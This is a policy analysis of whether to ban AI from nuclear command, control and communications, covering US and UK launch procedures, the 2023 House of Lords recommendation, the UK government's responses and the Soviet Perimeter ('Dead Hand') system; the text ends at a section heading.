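# Banning artificial intelligence from nuclear command, control and communications: the escalation-risk argument and its limits

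## How nuclear command, control and communications works and where AI could enter it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links by which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use, and transmits or withholds orders. Specialists sum up its purpose as "always/never", meaning that the weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use and must never go off otherwise. All nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) have shown interest in bringing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) into their armed forces, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2024). In December 2023 a House of Lords committee asked the UK government to lead efforts to prohibit AI in NC3. Whether such a ban would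 make nuclear war less likely depends a good deal on where in the system the AI would sit, since software that schedules maintenance has little in common with software that advises a president during an attack.

### From sensor to launch

The American system is the clearest public example. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing for members of the US Congress, includes an estimate that the system consists of about 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems.

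The first step is detection, in which infrared satellites pick up missile launches anywhere in the world and ground radars then track the missiles in flight. The next is assessment, or working out whether these signals amount to an attack on North America or US allies. For this the United States relies on what it calls dual phenomenology, the comparison of two independent sources that work on different physical principles, typically infrared and radar. A fault or natural event that causes a false reading in one kind of sensor is less likely to cause one in the other.

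If the warning looks serious, the president joins an emergency call with the defense secretary and the most senior military officers, who describe the possible attack and explain the options. The president alone then decides. Military leaders give advice, but neither they nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's account of US launch authority. The president can choose from prepared war plans in the "football", a satchel that a military aide always carries nearby, or, if there is time, ask Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces, to draw up something else. So officers do much of the thinking about which targets to hit, and with which weapons, long before any crisis.

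To order a strike, the president reads out codes from a personal identity card. The codes authenticate the order, which means only that they show it comes from the president. The order then travels over hardened satellites and other links, including aircraft that relay it to submarines underwater. The crews of the submarines, bombers and land-based missiles carry out the order, and they must obey it if it is lawful. The Congressional Research Service says doubts about an order's legality would be more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

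### How much time there is

Missiles fired from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the American coast in about half that, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, giving the same two figures as the time a president has to decide. The president would have less time than that, because every step needed to launch American missiles before the incoming warheads land must be completed during the flight. Some analysts estimate that the mechanical and administrative steps would leave the president fewer than 10 minutes to take in the warning, weigh the options and choose. If those steps took equally long in a submarine attack, a 15-minute flight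 would leave no time for a decision.

The deadline applies only to a leader who wants to launch before being hit. Launch on warning means launching after sensors report an attack but before the attacking warheads explode; American documents usually call it "launch under attack". It appeals to a state with missiles in fixed silos and a command system that an enemy could cripple in a first strike. The United States keeps the option, and some analysts think the Cold War system took shape around it, but no rule obliges a president to use it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* notes that US forces can withstand an initial attack, and that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on prompt launch. Submarines at sea and bombers already in the air would survive to retaliate later.

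Critics of the prompt option note that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War, any of which could have started a nuclear war if a president had acted on it within the half hour. They argue that removing the option would necessarily give the president more time for better information to arrive. Its defenders reply that a president can already choose to wait, and that nobody in the White House would be likely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. They also think having both options strengthens deterrence. This dispute is about doctrine and predates modern AI, but its outcome largely determines how much computer speed would matter.

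### The British arrangement

In peacetime the UK could not launch on warning. All its own nuclear weapons are for Trident missiles on four submarines, one of which is always on patrol in the deep ocean, where an enemy would struggle to find it. The patrolling submarine normally needs several days' notice to fire, and its missiles have had no targets set since 1994, according to *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019). John Gower, a retired rear admiral who oversaw nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, limited his account to public information. A prime minister can shorten the notice in a crisis and keep the change secret, because the submarine is already at sea and does not need to make any visible movement.

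In Britain, only the prime minister can authorise firing nuclear weapons. Defence minister Luke Pollard repeated this in written answers to Parliament after Britain and France agreed in July 2025 to coordinate their nuclear forces more closely, Allison reported in the UK Defence Journal. In a crisis, the prime minister may name deputies to take over the decision if the prime minister is killed. British officers have no formal role in advising whether to launch, Gower writes, beyond saying what the force can do, whereas American commanders take part in the president's conference.

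Once the prime minister has decided, staff draft a message naming the target package and the time of launch. The prime minister authenticates it, and two operators handle it together at every stage. On the submarine, two officers other than the captain authenticate and decode it. A message cancelling the order might not arrive in time, and nobody can redirect or destroy the missile after launch. Officials would therefore advise a doubtful prime minister to delay the order until the last safe moment. This procedure favours waiting, whereas the American one was "designed for speed and decisiveness", in the words of the former CIA director Michael Hayden.

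Shortly after taking office, each British prime minister writes a "letter of last resort" to the commander of each submarine, setting out what to do if an attack has destroyed the national leadership and so much of the communications network that no order can get through. Only the sitting prime minister knows what the letters contain, and a commander may open one only after a long series of checks indicates that such an attack has happened. For this to work, the submarine must carry everything it needs to launch, and British missiles have no permissive action links, the coded locks that would require a release code from outside. An enemy therefore cannot count on escaping retaliation by killing the prime minister and the deputies, whatever the letters say.

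If a letter orders retaliation, it is a form of pre-delegation, meaning that authority to use nuclear weapons is given in advance and applies if set conditions are met. Here a human officer has to judge whether they are met. At this stage the British system is slower and less centralised than the American one, so the argument that AI is needed to save minutes after a launch has little force. The British system does depend on the submarine staying hidden, however, and SIPRI singles out the use of machine learning underwater as a possible threat to that.

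### Three kinds of software under one name

A common definition of AI, from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, covers any computer system that performs tasks that traditionally required human intelligence. The definition therefore includes programs that differ greatly in how they work and how they fail.

Rule-based systems follow instructions their developers wrote in advance, such as raising a particular alert when a sensor reading has certain features. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can trace why. The Soviet Union and the United States both used such automation in their nuclear systems during the Cold War. These systems are rigid, because people must keep rewriting the rules as circumstances change, and they may respond poorly to a situation the rules don't cover.

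In machine learning, developers instead give an algorithm a large set of examples, and it adjusts numerical values, called parameters, until its outputs match the expected ones. The resulting model then applies those parameters to new data. Deep learning, the version behind most recent progress, uses many-layered networks that can detect very complex patterns in images, sound or radar signals, including patterns no programmer thought to describe. But the model may make errors when real conditions differ from its training examples. This is a problem for a warning system, since nobody has sensor records of a real large-scale nuclear attack to train it on. Even experts also often cannot explain why a model gave a particular output.

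Language models are machine-learning systems trained on enormous quantities of text. They can answer questions, summarise and offer advice on almost any subject, which makes them far more flexible than a program built to classify radar returns. Unlike a rule-based program, which might help sort satellite data, a language model could write a president a briefing on an adversary's intentions. But language models can also produce fluent statements that are false, so the briefing might look convincing even if it was wrong.

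If AI is defined broadly, a ban on AI in NC3 would cover automation that has been in service for decades, so anyone proposing a ban has to say which kind of software they mean.

### Where AI could enter

Secrecy makes it hard to establish what any state has installed. One of the more detailed public accounts is the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises an unclassified workshop of 30 specialists, some from the US government. Another is Mishra and Reiner's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), a technical primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The table lists one plausible use of AI for each link in the chain and what is publicly known about that use.

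| Link | Plausible use of AI | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Recognising a missile launch and its path in sensor data | Rule-based software in use, according to SIPRI; US work on machine learning likely but unconfirmed |
| Assessment | Merging many data streams into one picture | Rule-based fusion in US use, according to the Federation of American Scientists; a machine-learning example at the US-Canadian air defence command, according to Mishra and Reiner |
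| Consultation | A language model summarising intelligence for the conference | Conjecture |
| Decision | Comparing possible responses, or predicting an adversary's reaction | Stated US aim of using AI to speed human decisions; no specific tool confirmed |
| Authentication and transmission | Verifying that a message and its sender are genuine | Rule-based automation of secure transmission in use; machine learning conjectural |
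| Execution | Helping with missile targeting and guidance | Rule-based assistance in use; machine learning conjectural |

The machine-learning example is Pathfinder, a program at the North American Aerospace Defense Command that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that used to sit in separate systems. Mishra and Reiner present it as an aid to early warning, and operators can reportedly assess threats faster with it. Combining data for operators is a more limited role than deciding that a nuclear attack has begun, and no public evidence shows that the United States uses a learned model to make that decision. The same primer describes language-processing tools as "often" in use on communications within NC3, but it identifies no deployed system, so the claim is best treated as unconfirmed. The Federation of American Scientists found it unclear from public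 reporting whether any generative AI, the family that includes language models, has entered NC3.

Official US statements show more about where policy is heading than about what has been deployed. The Nuclear Posture Review of 2018, the government's periodic statement of nuclear policy, did not mention AI. By 2025 Strategic Command was telling Congress that it would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", with a human "in the loop", meaning that the system cannot act until a person approves. The command also referred to opportunities to bridge the gap towards adopting these tools in the nuclear architecture, which implies that much of the adoption was still to come. At its 2026 symposium Adm. Richard Correll, who now leads the command, listed the integration of AI and autonomous systems among the Pentagon's current tasks, according to Salem, in *STRATCOM*.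 He named NC3 modernisation as a separate item, so his remark does not establish that the AI is going into NC3. Participants in the 2025 workshop also thought much of the American system was too old to run modern AI without first being rebuilt.

Some uses of AI fall outside the launch sequence. Software that predicts when a component will fail could make the force safer, and the workshop participants broadly agreed that it carried little risk. They worried more about uses closer to decisions made under time pressure, when nobody could check the output against reality. They also placed war planning among the higher-risk uses, even though it isn't done under time pressure, because the data on an adversary's capabilities and likely behaviour may be biased or theoretical.

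Time is also the main benefit that advocates claim for AI in this setting. If software shortened detection and assessment, a president with less than 10 minutes to decide might have a few more. Some workshop participants thought this worth having, but others feared that quick machine analysis would encourage quick decisions and speed up the whole conflict. Nobody seems to have tested which effect would dominate, or whether AI would do better than simpler remedies. A state could also gain time without new software by changing its doctrine so that it no longer planned to fire before impact.

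### Kinds of escalation

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. It can happen in three ways, and AI affects each differently.

- **Deliberate:** the rise is intended. A state that is losing a conventional war fires one nuclear weapon to frighten its opponent into stopping.
- **Inadvertent:** an intended act crosses a line its author did not see. A state disables a satellite to disrupt conventional forces, unaware that the satellite also carries nuclear orders, and the victim concludes that a nuclear strike is coming.
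- **Accidental:** the act itself was unintended. A software fault launches a missile that nobody ordered.

On these definitions, a launch in response to a false warning is inadvertent rather than accidental, because the leader means to give the order but wrongly believes it is retaliation rather than a first strike. This distinction matters for AI policy because requiring a human decision before any launch guards against the faulty missile in the last example, but gives much less protection against a leader who decides freely on bad information or trusts a machine's assessment too readily.

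The satellite example is plausible because the United States already uses one constellation of hardened satellites for both nuclear and conventional communications, according to the Congressional Research Service. In October 2024, Gen. Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor at Strategic Command, named closer integration of nuclear and conventional forces as a benefit of AI, as reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025). Shared systems may well make a military more effective, but they also make it harder for an opponent to tell whether an attack on those systems is part of a nuclear or a conventional war.

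Johnson told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that AI-enabled weapons raise the risk of escalation, particularly inadvertent and accidental escalation. His reasons included unclear thresholds between nuclear powers and the shrinking time for deliberation. SIPRI (2025) argues more cautiously that the risk of miscalculation may rise where automated capabilities push decision makers to react faster. Both arguments are about how people would behave in a crisis that has not happened. They apply to AI in conventional weapons and intelligence as well as to software inside NC3, but a ban confined to NC3 would not cover those other uses.

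## What the House of Lords inquiry concluded and how the government answered

The call for a ban came from the AI in Weapon Systems Committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. The House set up the committee on 31 January 2023. Its task was to study weapons that can select and attack targets with little or no human intervention, according to Computer Weekly's *Lords committee urges caution on UK use of autonomous weapons*; nuclear weapons were not its main subject. Lord Lisvane, a former Clerk of the House of Commons, chaired the committee, which published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023.

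The committee did not seek to ban AI from conventional weapons. It asked the government to define autonomous weapons, to ensure human control throughout each system's life, and to work for an international agreement prohibiting systems that could not comply with humanitarian law. It was stricter about nuclear weapons, and at paragraph 161 it asked the government to lead international efforts towards "a prohibition on the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications".

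Read literally, this is a full NC3 ban, a rule against using AI anywhere in the system. A narrower launch-decision ban would stop AI from deciding on or starting nuclear use but would not prohibit its other uses. The committee and the government agreed on something close to a launch-decision ban, but never on a full NC3 ban.

### The committee's argument

The committee gave its reasons briefly in its own summary, UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023). Laid out as premises, they are:

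1. AI leaves less time for decisions, which may increase tension, miscommunication and misunderstanding.
2. Using AI in NC3 could start arms races, or make states more likely to escalate to nuclear use in a crisis, intentionally or accidentally.
3. An adversary could hack an AI tool.
4. An adversary could tamper with the data from which the tool learns.
5. People could take the tool's outputs for facts when they are only statistical correlations.

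The committee thought that hacking, bad data and misread outputs could all lead to catastrophe. It concluded that the risks of current AI systems and the added risk of escalation were particularly concerning in NC3, so the UK should seek a ban on AI there.

The fifth premise needs explanation. A model trained to recognise missile launches compares new sensor readings with patterns in its training data. When it reports a launch, the readings strongly resemble those patterns, but this does not establish that anyone fired a missile. An officer who passes the report on as "a launch" presents a likelihood as a fact, and a leader further up the chain may have no way of knowing that it was only a likelihood.

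In its second premise, the committee divided escalation into intentional and accidental, without a separate category for inadvertent escalation. Yet the misunderstandings in its first premise and the misread outputs in its fifth would mostly lead to inadvertent escalation, and a human decision before launch offers only limited protection against that.

The committee also accepted that AI could make NC3 more effective. Lisvane gave three examples when the Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024 (Parallel Parliament, 2024). Machine learning could improve detection by early-warning systems, help analysts cross-check intelligence from different sources, and help protect NC3 from cyberattack. These concessions are substantial because better detection and cross-checking might expose a false warning, and better cyber defence would reduce the hacking risk in the third premise. Lisvane then listed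 the dangers, but he did not explain how the committee had weighed them against the benefits.

The committee's reference to "current" AI systems also limits the argument. Some of the committee's reasons, such as the danger of misread outputs, might weaken if developers made the technology more reliable or easier to interpret. The worry about arms races would not weaken and might grow, since a state would have more to gain from a system that worked well.

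### What King and Johnson told the committee

On 15 June 2023 the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee questioned two nuclear weapons specialists: Johnson, whose warnings about inadvertent and accidental escalation appear earlier in this report, and Christopher King, who headed the weapons of mass destruction branch of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.

King first argued that eliminating nuclear weapons would avoid these risks altogether. He then warned against pre-delegation, calling it "extremely dangerous" to give AI advance authority to launch, for instance through a "dead hand", a system that would retaliate without a human order. He acknowledged an argument that this might strengthen deterrence for a while, but thought it would ultimately make accidental or mistaken nuclear use more likely. A ban on AI making launch decisions would address this hazard directly.

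It would do less about King's next concern, that people need accurate information and as much time as possible even when they keep control of the weapons. He listed the weaknesses of AI in any weapon system, including inadequate training, corrupted data, unpredictable behaviour and outputs that nobody can explain. He saw these as the same problems as elsewhere in the military, but with "potentially existential consequences".

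King was equally worried about attackers using AI. They could use it to hack early-warning systems or feed them false data so that they registered a nonexistent nuclear strike. He thought third parties and even sophisticated non-state groups might manage this. Fear of such interference could also create a "use it or lose it" situation, in which leaders who expect to lose control of their weapons feel pressure to fire them first. A ban on AI inside a state's own NC3 would not remove this danger, because the attacker's software would be elsewhere. The ban could increase the danger if it also deprived the defender of AI tools for detecting the intrusion.

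Johnson looked beyond NC3 and argued that AI makes other weapons more powerful, including hypersonic missiles, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons. He also thought AI would inevitably spread into the nuclear field, though to different degrees in different countries. His reasons included the advantage of moving first and the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself alarm its rivals and prompt them to respond in kind.

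The committee's recommendation went well beyond what the two specialist witnesses asked for in this session, as neither proposed a full ban on AI in NC3. Johnson suggested rules requiring human supervision, clear responsibility for errors, back-up systems and fail-safes. He also wanted AI systems to be capable of "graceful degradation", meaning that they would keep working reasonably well in unfamiliar situations. He proposed outright bans only on the autonomous launch of nuclear weapons and on attacks against NC3 systems or the satellites that serve them. When Baroness Hodgson, a committee member, asked each witness for a single recommendation to the UK, King said it should work with other nuclear-armed states on practical measures to reduce risk, including human control over launches. Johnson wanted the Ministry of Defence to give more practical guidance on developing and using AI in NC3,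 which assumes that NC3 will include some AI.

King doubted that states could reach a legally binding agreement in the political climate of the time, or verify one. He still considered an agreement worth seeking. He said that even a non-binding one could build confidence if every nuclear-armed state joined, especially if it also prohibited interference with NC3. He suggested the 2026 review conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons as a possible venue, though he was not very hopeful about it.

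The Bishop of Coventry, another member, asked about a bill then before the US Congress, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. Johnson said it would bar the use of federal money to launch nuclear weapons with an automated system that lacks "meaningful human control". Its supporters argue that a launch requires judgement and accountability, which current AI lacks, and that a machine could not meet legal requirements such as telling military targets from civilians. Johnson added that if the United States openly adopted automated launch, its rivals would probably soon do the same.

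He then gave three arguments against the bill. It might weaken deterrence by hindering efforts to process data faster. It might leave the president less time to decide, since machine learning could speed up the flow of information before a decision. It might also undermine strategic stability, because Russia and China would have little reason to negotiate if the United States ruled out AI in its nuclear systems while they were adopting it. Johnson found this last argument persuasive.

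But a rule against launching without human control would not stop the United States from using machine learning to sort warning data. The first two objections therefore have little force against the bill as Johnson described it, though they have much more against a full NC3 ban. The third also depends on the assumption that the bill would rule out AI altogether. On this account, the bill's opponents were objecting to a broader ban than it proposed.

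### The narrower claim in Lisvane's interview

Lisvane described the committee's view more narrowly on the day it published the report. In Salerno-Garthwaite's *Lords MoD need complete reset for AI and autonomous weapons* (2023), an interview for Army Technology, he said the committee had firmly rejected "consigning decisions" about nuclear weapons to AI because of the danger of escalation. But he allowed that AI-assisted intelligence gathering may feed into political and military decisions, particularly when tension is high.

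Consigning a decision to AI means letting AI make it, which a launch-decision ban would prohibit. A full NC3 ban would also prohibit AI in the sensors, analysis and communications that support the decision, even software that only sorts information for a person to consider.

The interview can be reconciled with the report, because intelligence agencies do much of their work outside NC3. A state could keep AI out of its warning and command systems and still let its agencies use AI to study an adversary. Lisvane's speech the following April suggests that he wanted the wider ban, since he complained that the government would not commit to "removing AI entirely". But the reason he gave in the interview, the danger of handing over decisions, supports only the narrower ban, so the case for the wider one has to rest on the committee's other reasons.

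The committee's first premise, that AI would compress the time for decisions, assumes that states will use faster analysis to act faster, or will feel they must because a rival is doing so. Faster assessment could also give a leader longer to think. The assumption may well be right, but the premise then counts only against AI that assesses attacks or advises on responses, and has almost no bearing on software that predicts when a radio will need repair. It also has less force for Britain than for the United States, since in peacetime the British submarine on patrol normally needs days of notice to fire. This may be why the premise makes more sense as a reason for an international rule than for a purely British one.

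The arms-race argument is that states will adopt AI because they fear others are adopting it. If so, the remedy has to be mutual, as the committee recognised when it called for international efforts. A state that gave up AI alone might set an example, but its rivals would still have other reasons for wanting the technology. The argument is strongest for automated launch and rapid decision tools, where falling behind might look dangerous, and weak for routine maintenance.

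An attacker can hack any computer system or corrupt its data, including the rule-based programs that nuclear forces have used for decades. This risk justifies a special rule for AI only if AI is easier to attack, or harder to check after an attack, than the software it replaces. That is plausible for machine learning, because engineers often cannot trace why a model produced a particular output. It does not apply in the same way to older automation, which a broad definition of AI would also cover. The committee also accepted that AI could help defend NC3 against cyberattack, so whether AI would make NC3 more or less secure overall is a technical question that the general argument cannot settle.

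The committee's best reason for going further than a launch-decision ban is the risk that correlations will be mistaken for facts. A prime minister who mistakes a probable launch for a confirmed one could make a disastrous decision while still having full authority over the weapons. Yet the same mistake could arise from the AI-enabled intelligence that Lisvane was prepared to accept. If an agency outside NC3 ran the same model and sent its conclusions to the prime minister, the danger would be just as great, even if the government complied with a full NC3 ban.

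Together, these reasons support limits on machine learning in early warning, assessment and decision support (software that informs or advises the person who decides), as well as in the launch decision. They do not justify removing every kind of AI from every part of NC3, and some also apply outside NC3. A supporter of the full ban could argue that states would find it easier to agree on and keep to one simple prohibition than a long list of permitted uses, but the committee's summary does not include that argument.

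Lisvane appealed instead to the scale of the possible harm. He told the debate that the risk of "potentially apocalyptic consequences" meant the government should at least lead efforts towards a prohibition. But if AI could also help prevent a mistaken launch, leaving it out might have apocalyptic consequences too. The Earl of Erroll made a similar point in the same debate. He recalled a false warning of an attack on the United States and said an AI system might have spotted the error more easily than people did, or "might have done the opposite". For that reason, he wanted a person to be able to intervene.

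Later writers have tended to consider each use of AI separately. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), for example, weighs benefits in areas such as predictive maintenance against the risks inherent in machine learning. There is more agreement about the launch decision. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) described a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch.

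### The government's reply

The government replied on 21 February 2024, according to Technology's Legal Edge, *Building a smarter smartbomb* (2024). Its answer on nuclear weapons takes up one paragraph of *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). The government repeated its public commitment that people would keep political control of British nuclear weapons at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". It also said that the UK was encouraging other nuclear states to make a similar commitment and would continue to promote international discussion of the strategic risks of AI.

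This commitment, usually shortened to human political control, rules out giving a machine authority over the weapons, but it does not rule out using AI to detect an attack, assess it or prepare advice. Ministers used the word "regardless", so they plainly wanted the pledge to hold whether or not such systems exist, and the wording therefore does not show that Britain has put any AI into NC3.

The paragraph does not directly answer the request for a prohibition. Elsewhere in the response, ministers disagreed with the committee openly. When the committee asked for a definition of autonomous weapons, the UK Government replied that it "does not agree". It feared that campaigners would treat any official definition as the starting point for a new treaty banning certain systems. It also expected adversaries to use legal instruments to restrain responsible states while continuing unsafe work themselves.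 Ministers may have had the same worries about a ban on AI in NC3, but they did not say so or give the committee any other reason.

The government accepted that AI could contribute to escalation without any machine controlling a weapon. The committee had warned at paragraph 149 that autonomous weapons must not unintentionally increase the risk of escalation. In reply, ministers described research into miscommunication and "inadvertent military escalation" at times of tension, and work with AI companies on safeguards. They said they would use export controls, where appropriate, to limit the spread of sensitive technologies. The two sides agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. The committee wanted to remove AI from nuclear command, control and communications, while the government proposed to study and manage the risks.

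The government's nuclear pledge also differs from its promises about military AI in general. For all AI-enabled military systems, it promised meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement" over a system's whole life. It said this meant qualified people using their judgement at many points to direct or limit what the system does. These general promises presumably apply to strategic systems too. But in the nuclear paragraph ministers mentioned only political control, and did not explain how much independent judgement the staff who assess warnings or draft advice would have to exercise.

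The government's reply to the committee restated existing policy. Baroness Goldie, then a defence minister, had used almost the same sentence in a Lords exchange on nuclear failsafe reviews on 6 March 2023, about three months before King and Johnson gave evidence (Parallel Parliament, *Nuclear Weapons*, 2023). The UK had also made a joint pledge on human control with the United States and France in 2022. Johnson had told the committee that ministers needed to reconcile their interest in AI for NC3 with an "AI-free nuclear pledge", but Goldie's wording did not commit the government to keeping the system free of AI.

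### The 2024 debate and the answer of 2025

In the April 2024 debate, Lisvane gave the government "two cheers". He welcomed six parts of its response, including the principle that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, but none was specific to nuclear weapons. He said ministers had accepted human control in NC3 but had not committed to removing AI from it.

No other speaker argued for removing AI from nuclear command, control and communications entirely, although Lord Holmes of Richmond said he agreed with nearly all the committee's recommendations. Lord Hamilton of Epsom, a Conservative committee member and former defence minister, wanted Britain to adopt AI so as not to fall behind its enemies. On nuclear weapons, he shared Lisvane's concern about "leaving all this to machines", which he said could easily go wrong, but he thought the UK should act "unilaterally" to ensure that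 human control remained "an element" in their use. Britain could do this without waiting for a treaty, but it is a modest standard, because a system that used a great deal of AI could still have an element of human control.

Lord Stevens of Birmingham also supported the committee, and understood it to have "rightly" reasserted that nuclear weapons must remain under human control. That principle fits a ban on AI in launch decisions better than a ban across all of nuclear command, control and communications. He cited Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. Petrov's job was to assess the warning, and he had no political authority over the Soviet arsenal. If his case is a reason for caution, it is a reason to preserve human judgement in assessing warnings as well as in deciding to launch, and the government's pledge of political control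 does not guarantee human judgement in assessing warnings.

Replying for the government, the Earl of Minto spoke about what he called "autonomous nuclear weapons" and urged all other nuclear states to match Britain's commitment to human political control. This addressed the fear of machines launching weapons by themselves, but Minto did not say whether the government would pursue the prohibition on AI throughout NC3 that Lisvane had asked about. Closing the debate, Lisvane said that he and the minister would have to agree to disagree on some issues, at least for the time being.

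The Labour government elected in July 2024 kept its predecessor's formula. In February 2025 Lord West of Spithead, a former head of the Royal Navy, asked what work was under way to integrate AI into nuclear command, control and communications, who was doing it, and whether ministers had commissioned research to identify and manage high-risk uses. Lord Coaker, the defence minister, replied on 20 February that only the prime minister could authorise the use of British nuclear weapons, and that, in line with long-standing policy, he would not discuss detailed command and control matters (Parallel Parliament, *Nuclear Weapons*, 2025). He then repeated the pledge of human political control, again "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems".

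The UK Defence Journal's headline, *Britain confirms AI will not be given access to nukes*, overstated Coaker's answer. He had ruled out a machine authorising a launch, but had neither confirmed nor excluded the use of AI in the systems that inform the prime minister or carry the order. He said research was under way to identify, understand and mitigate the risks of AI "in sensitive applications", but did not say whether these included NC3.

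His refusal to go further also related to the committee's wider complaint about military AI. The committee had asked ministers to give Parliament enough information to examine their policy, and warned them not to use secrecy to avoid accountability. In 2024 the government promised to share suitable information about classified programmes through "appropriate mechanisms". Coaker's answer to West did not indicate whether any such mechanism covered AI in NC3.

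## Automating the decision to launch

No speaker in the Lords debate wanted a machine to authorise a launch. Yet the Soviet Union built a system that came close to doing so, and two American deterrence specialists have argued that the United States may need one too. Under a ban on automating the launch decision, states would give up any benefits of automatic retaliation, so the size of those benefits matters.

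### Why a state might want automatic retaliation

The main purpose of automating the launch decision is to defeat a decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill a country's leaders or cut them off before they can order a reply. An enemy might think a first strike worthwhile if it believes that destroying the capital quickly enough would leave the surviving missile crews waiting for an order that never comes. But if retaliation is certain whether or not anyone in the capital survives, the enemy gains nothing by killing the leadership.

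An automatic retaliation system deters only an enemy who knows or suspects that it exists. A secret system can still reassure the leaders who have it. Leaders who expect an attack to disable their command system are under pressure to launch at the first warning, or even earlier. If they are confident that their missiles will fire anyway, they can wait to see whether any warheads arrive. Automatic retaliation might therefore make leaders less likely to launch on a false warning, while adding the risk that the system itself launches by mistake.

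Soviet officials had reason to want that reassurance. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, published a Pentagon contractor's interviews with former Soviet officers, analysts and weapons designers, nearly all of whom said they had believed the United States was preparing for a first strike. One was Viktor Surikov, who had worked on missiles and their control systems for more than 30 years. According to the interview record in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), he said that knowledgeable Soviet leaders doubted their forces could absorb an attack and respond effectively, if at all, and so preferred to strike first if war looked imminent. Guaranteed retaliation could seem safer than striking first.

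### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet answer was Perimeter, known informally as the Dead Hand. Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, described it from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials corroborated key details. In his account, the system works as follows:

1. In a crisis, the general staff, the highest military body, sends a message to a special radio station near Moscow. The message contains part of the code that unlocks the missiles, and it allows the station to act on its own.
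2. Electronic devices check for a break in communications with the general staff and for nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If the devices register both, the equipment composes a launch order, complete with unlock codes. It sends the order through a buried antenna to rocket sites as far as 600 miles away.
4. Communications rockets at those sites record the order and launch themselves.
5. The rockets fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, transmitting the order directly to the nuclear missiles, which fire without any action by local crews.

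On 13 November 1984 US intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart. Blair identified this as a test of Perimeter. The first was a communications rocket that relayed a launch order to the second, a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. The test is good evidence that the relay worked, but much weaker evidence about the sensors, since there was no nuclear attack for them to detect.

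Accounts disagree on how much the system left to people between the second and third steps. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a system that passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* summarises a magazine story in which, once a chain of conditions was met, a person likewise decided whether to press a button. A 2009 account on Daily Kos, a political blog and so a weaker source, describes three or four duty officers working through a checklist. They gained the power to launch after confirming that the leadership had switched the system on, that communications were dead, and that seismic and other evidence pointed to nuclear strikes.

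The Soviet witnesses contradict one another too. Surikov said he and his staff had designed a trigger that would use seismic, light and radiation sensors to launch the communications rockets automatically if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. His institute's director and the Communist Party official in charge of military industry both approved it. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, apparently after he became chief of the general staff in September 1984, rejected it on another general's advice, and Surikov said nobody built it. Colonel-General Andrian Danilevich also said that the Soviets had explored automatic triggers and stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Burr and Savranskaya report that several other interviewees told the same researchers that the military had deployed the automatic trigger, for activation only in a crisis.

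There is little doubt about the communications rockets themselves. The dispute is over whether sensors alone could launch them, and the evidence favours a human crew. Surikov had no obvious reason to deny that his own design went into service. His dates also fit those in West Hawaii Today (2012), which calls Perimeter "partially automatic" and says it went on combat duty in 1985. Still, because the testimony is contradictory, a fully automatic version cannot be ruled out. Russia's present arrangements are even less certain, although a former commander of its missile forces has described Perimeter as improved and functioning.

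A crew would have been a safeguard, but perhaps a weak one. Officers sealed in a bunker would have known little beyond what their instruments showed, and if every item on the checklist was satisfied, they would have had few grounds for refusing to launch. They could still have hesitated or tried another communication line. Perimeter's other safeguards may have mattered as much. The leadership had to switch it on, and it required signs of nuclear explosions, so a false report of approaching missiles alone would not have triggered it.

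Perimeter also shows why the wording of a ban matters. It followed fixed rules, so a ban that covered only machine learning would not apply to it. If a crew did have the final say, the state that owned the system could truthfully claim to have a human in the loop, even though the system existed to launch missiles after the political leadership was dead.

The United States dealt with the same problem by relying on people. Blair wrote that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, it gave military commanders authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. This is called pre-delegation, and Britain's letters of last resort can be another example. A commander with this authority might act rashly or refuse to act. A machine would do neither, but it could not detect that a situation was one its designers had never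 imagined.

### The case for an American dead hand

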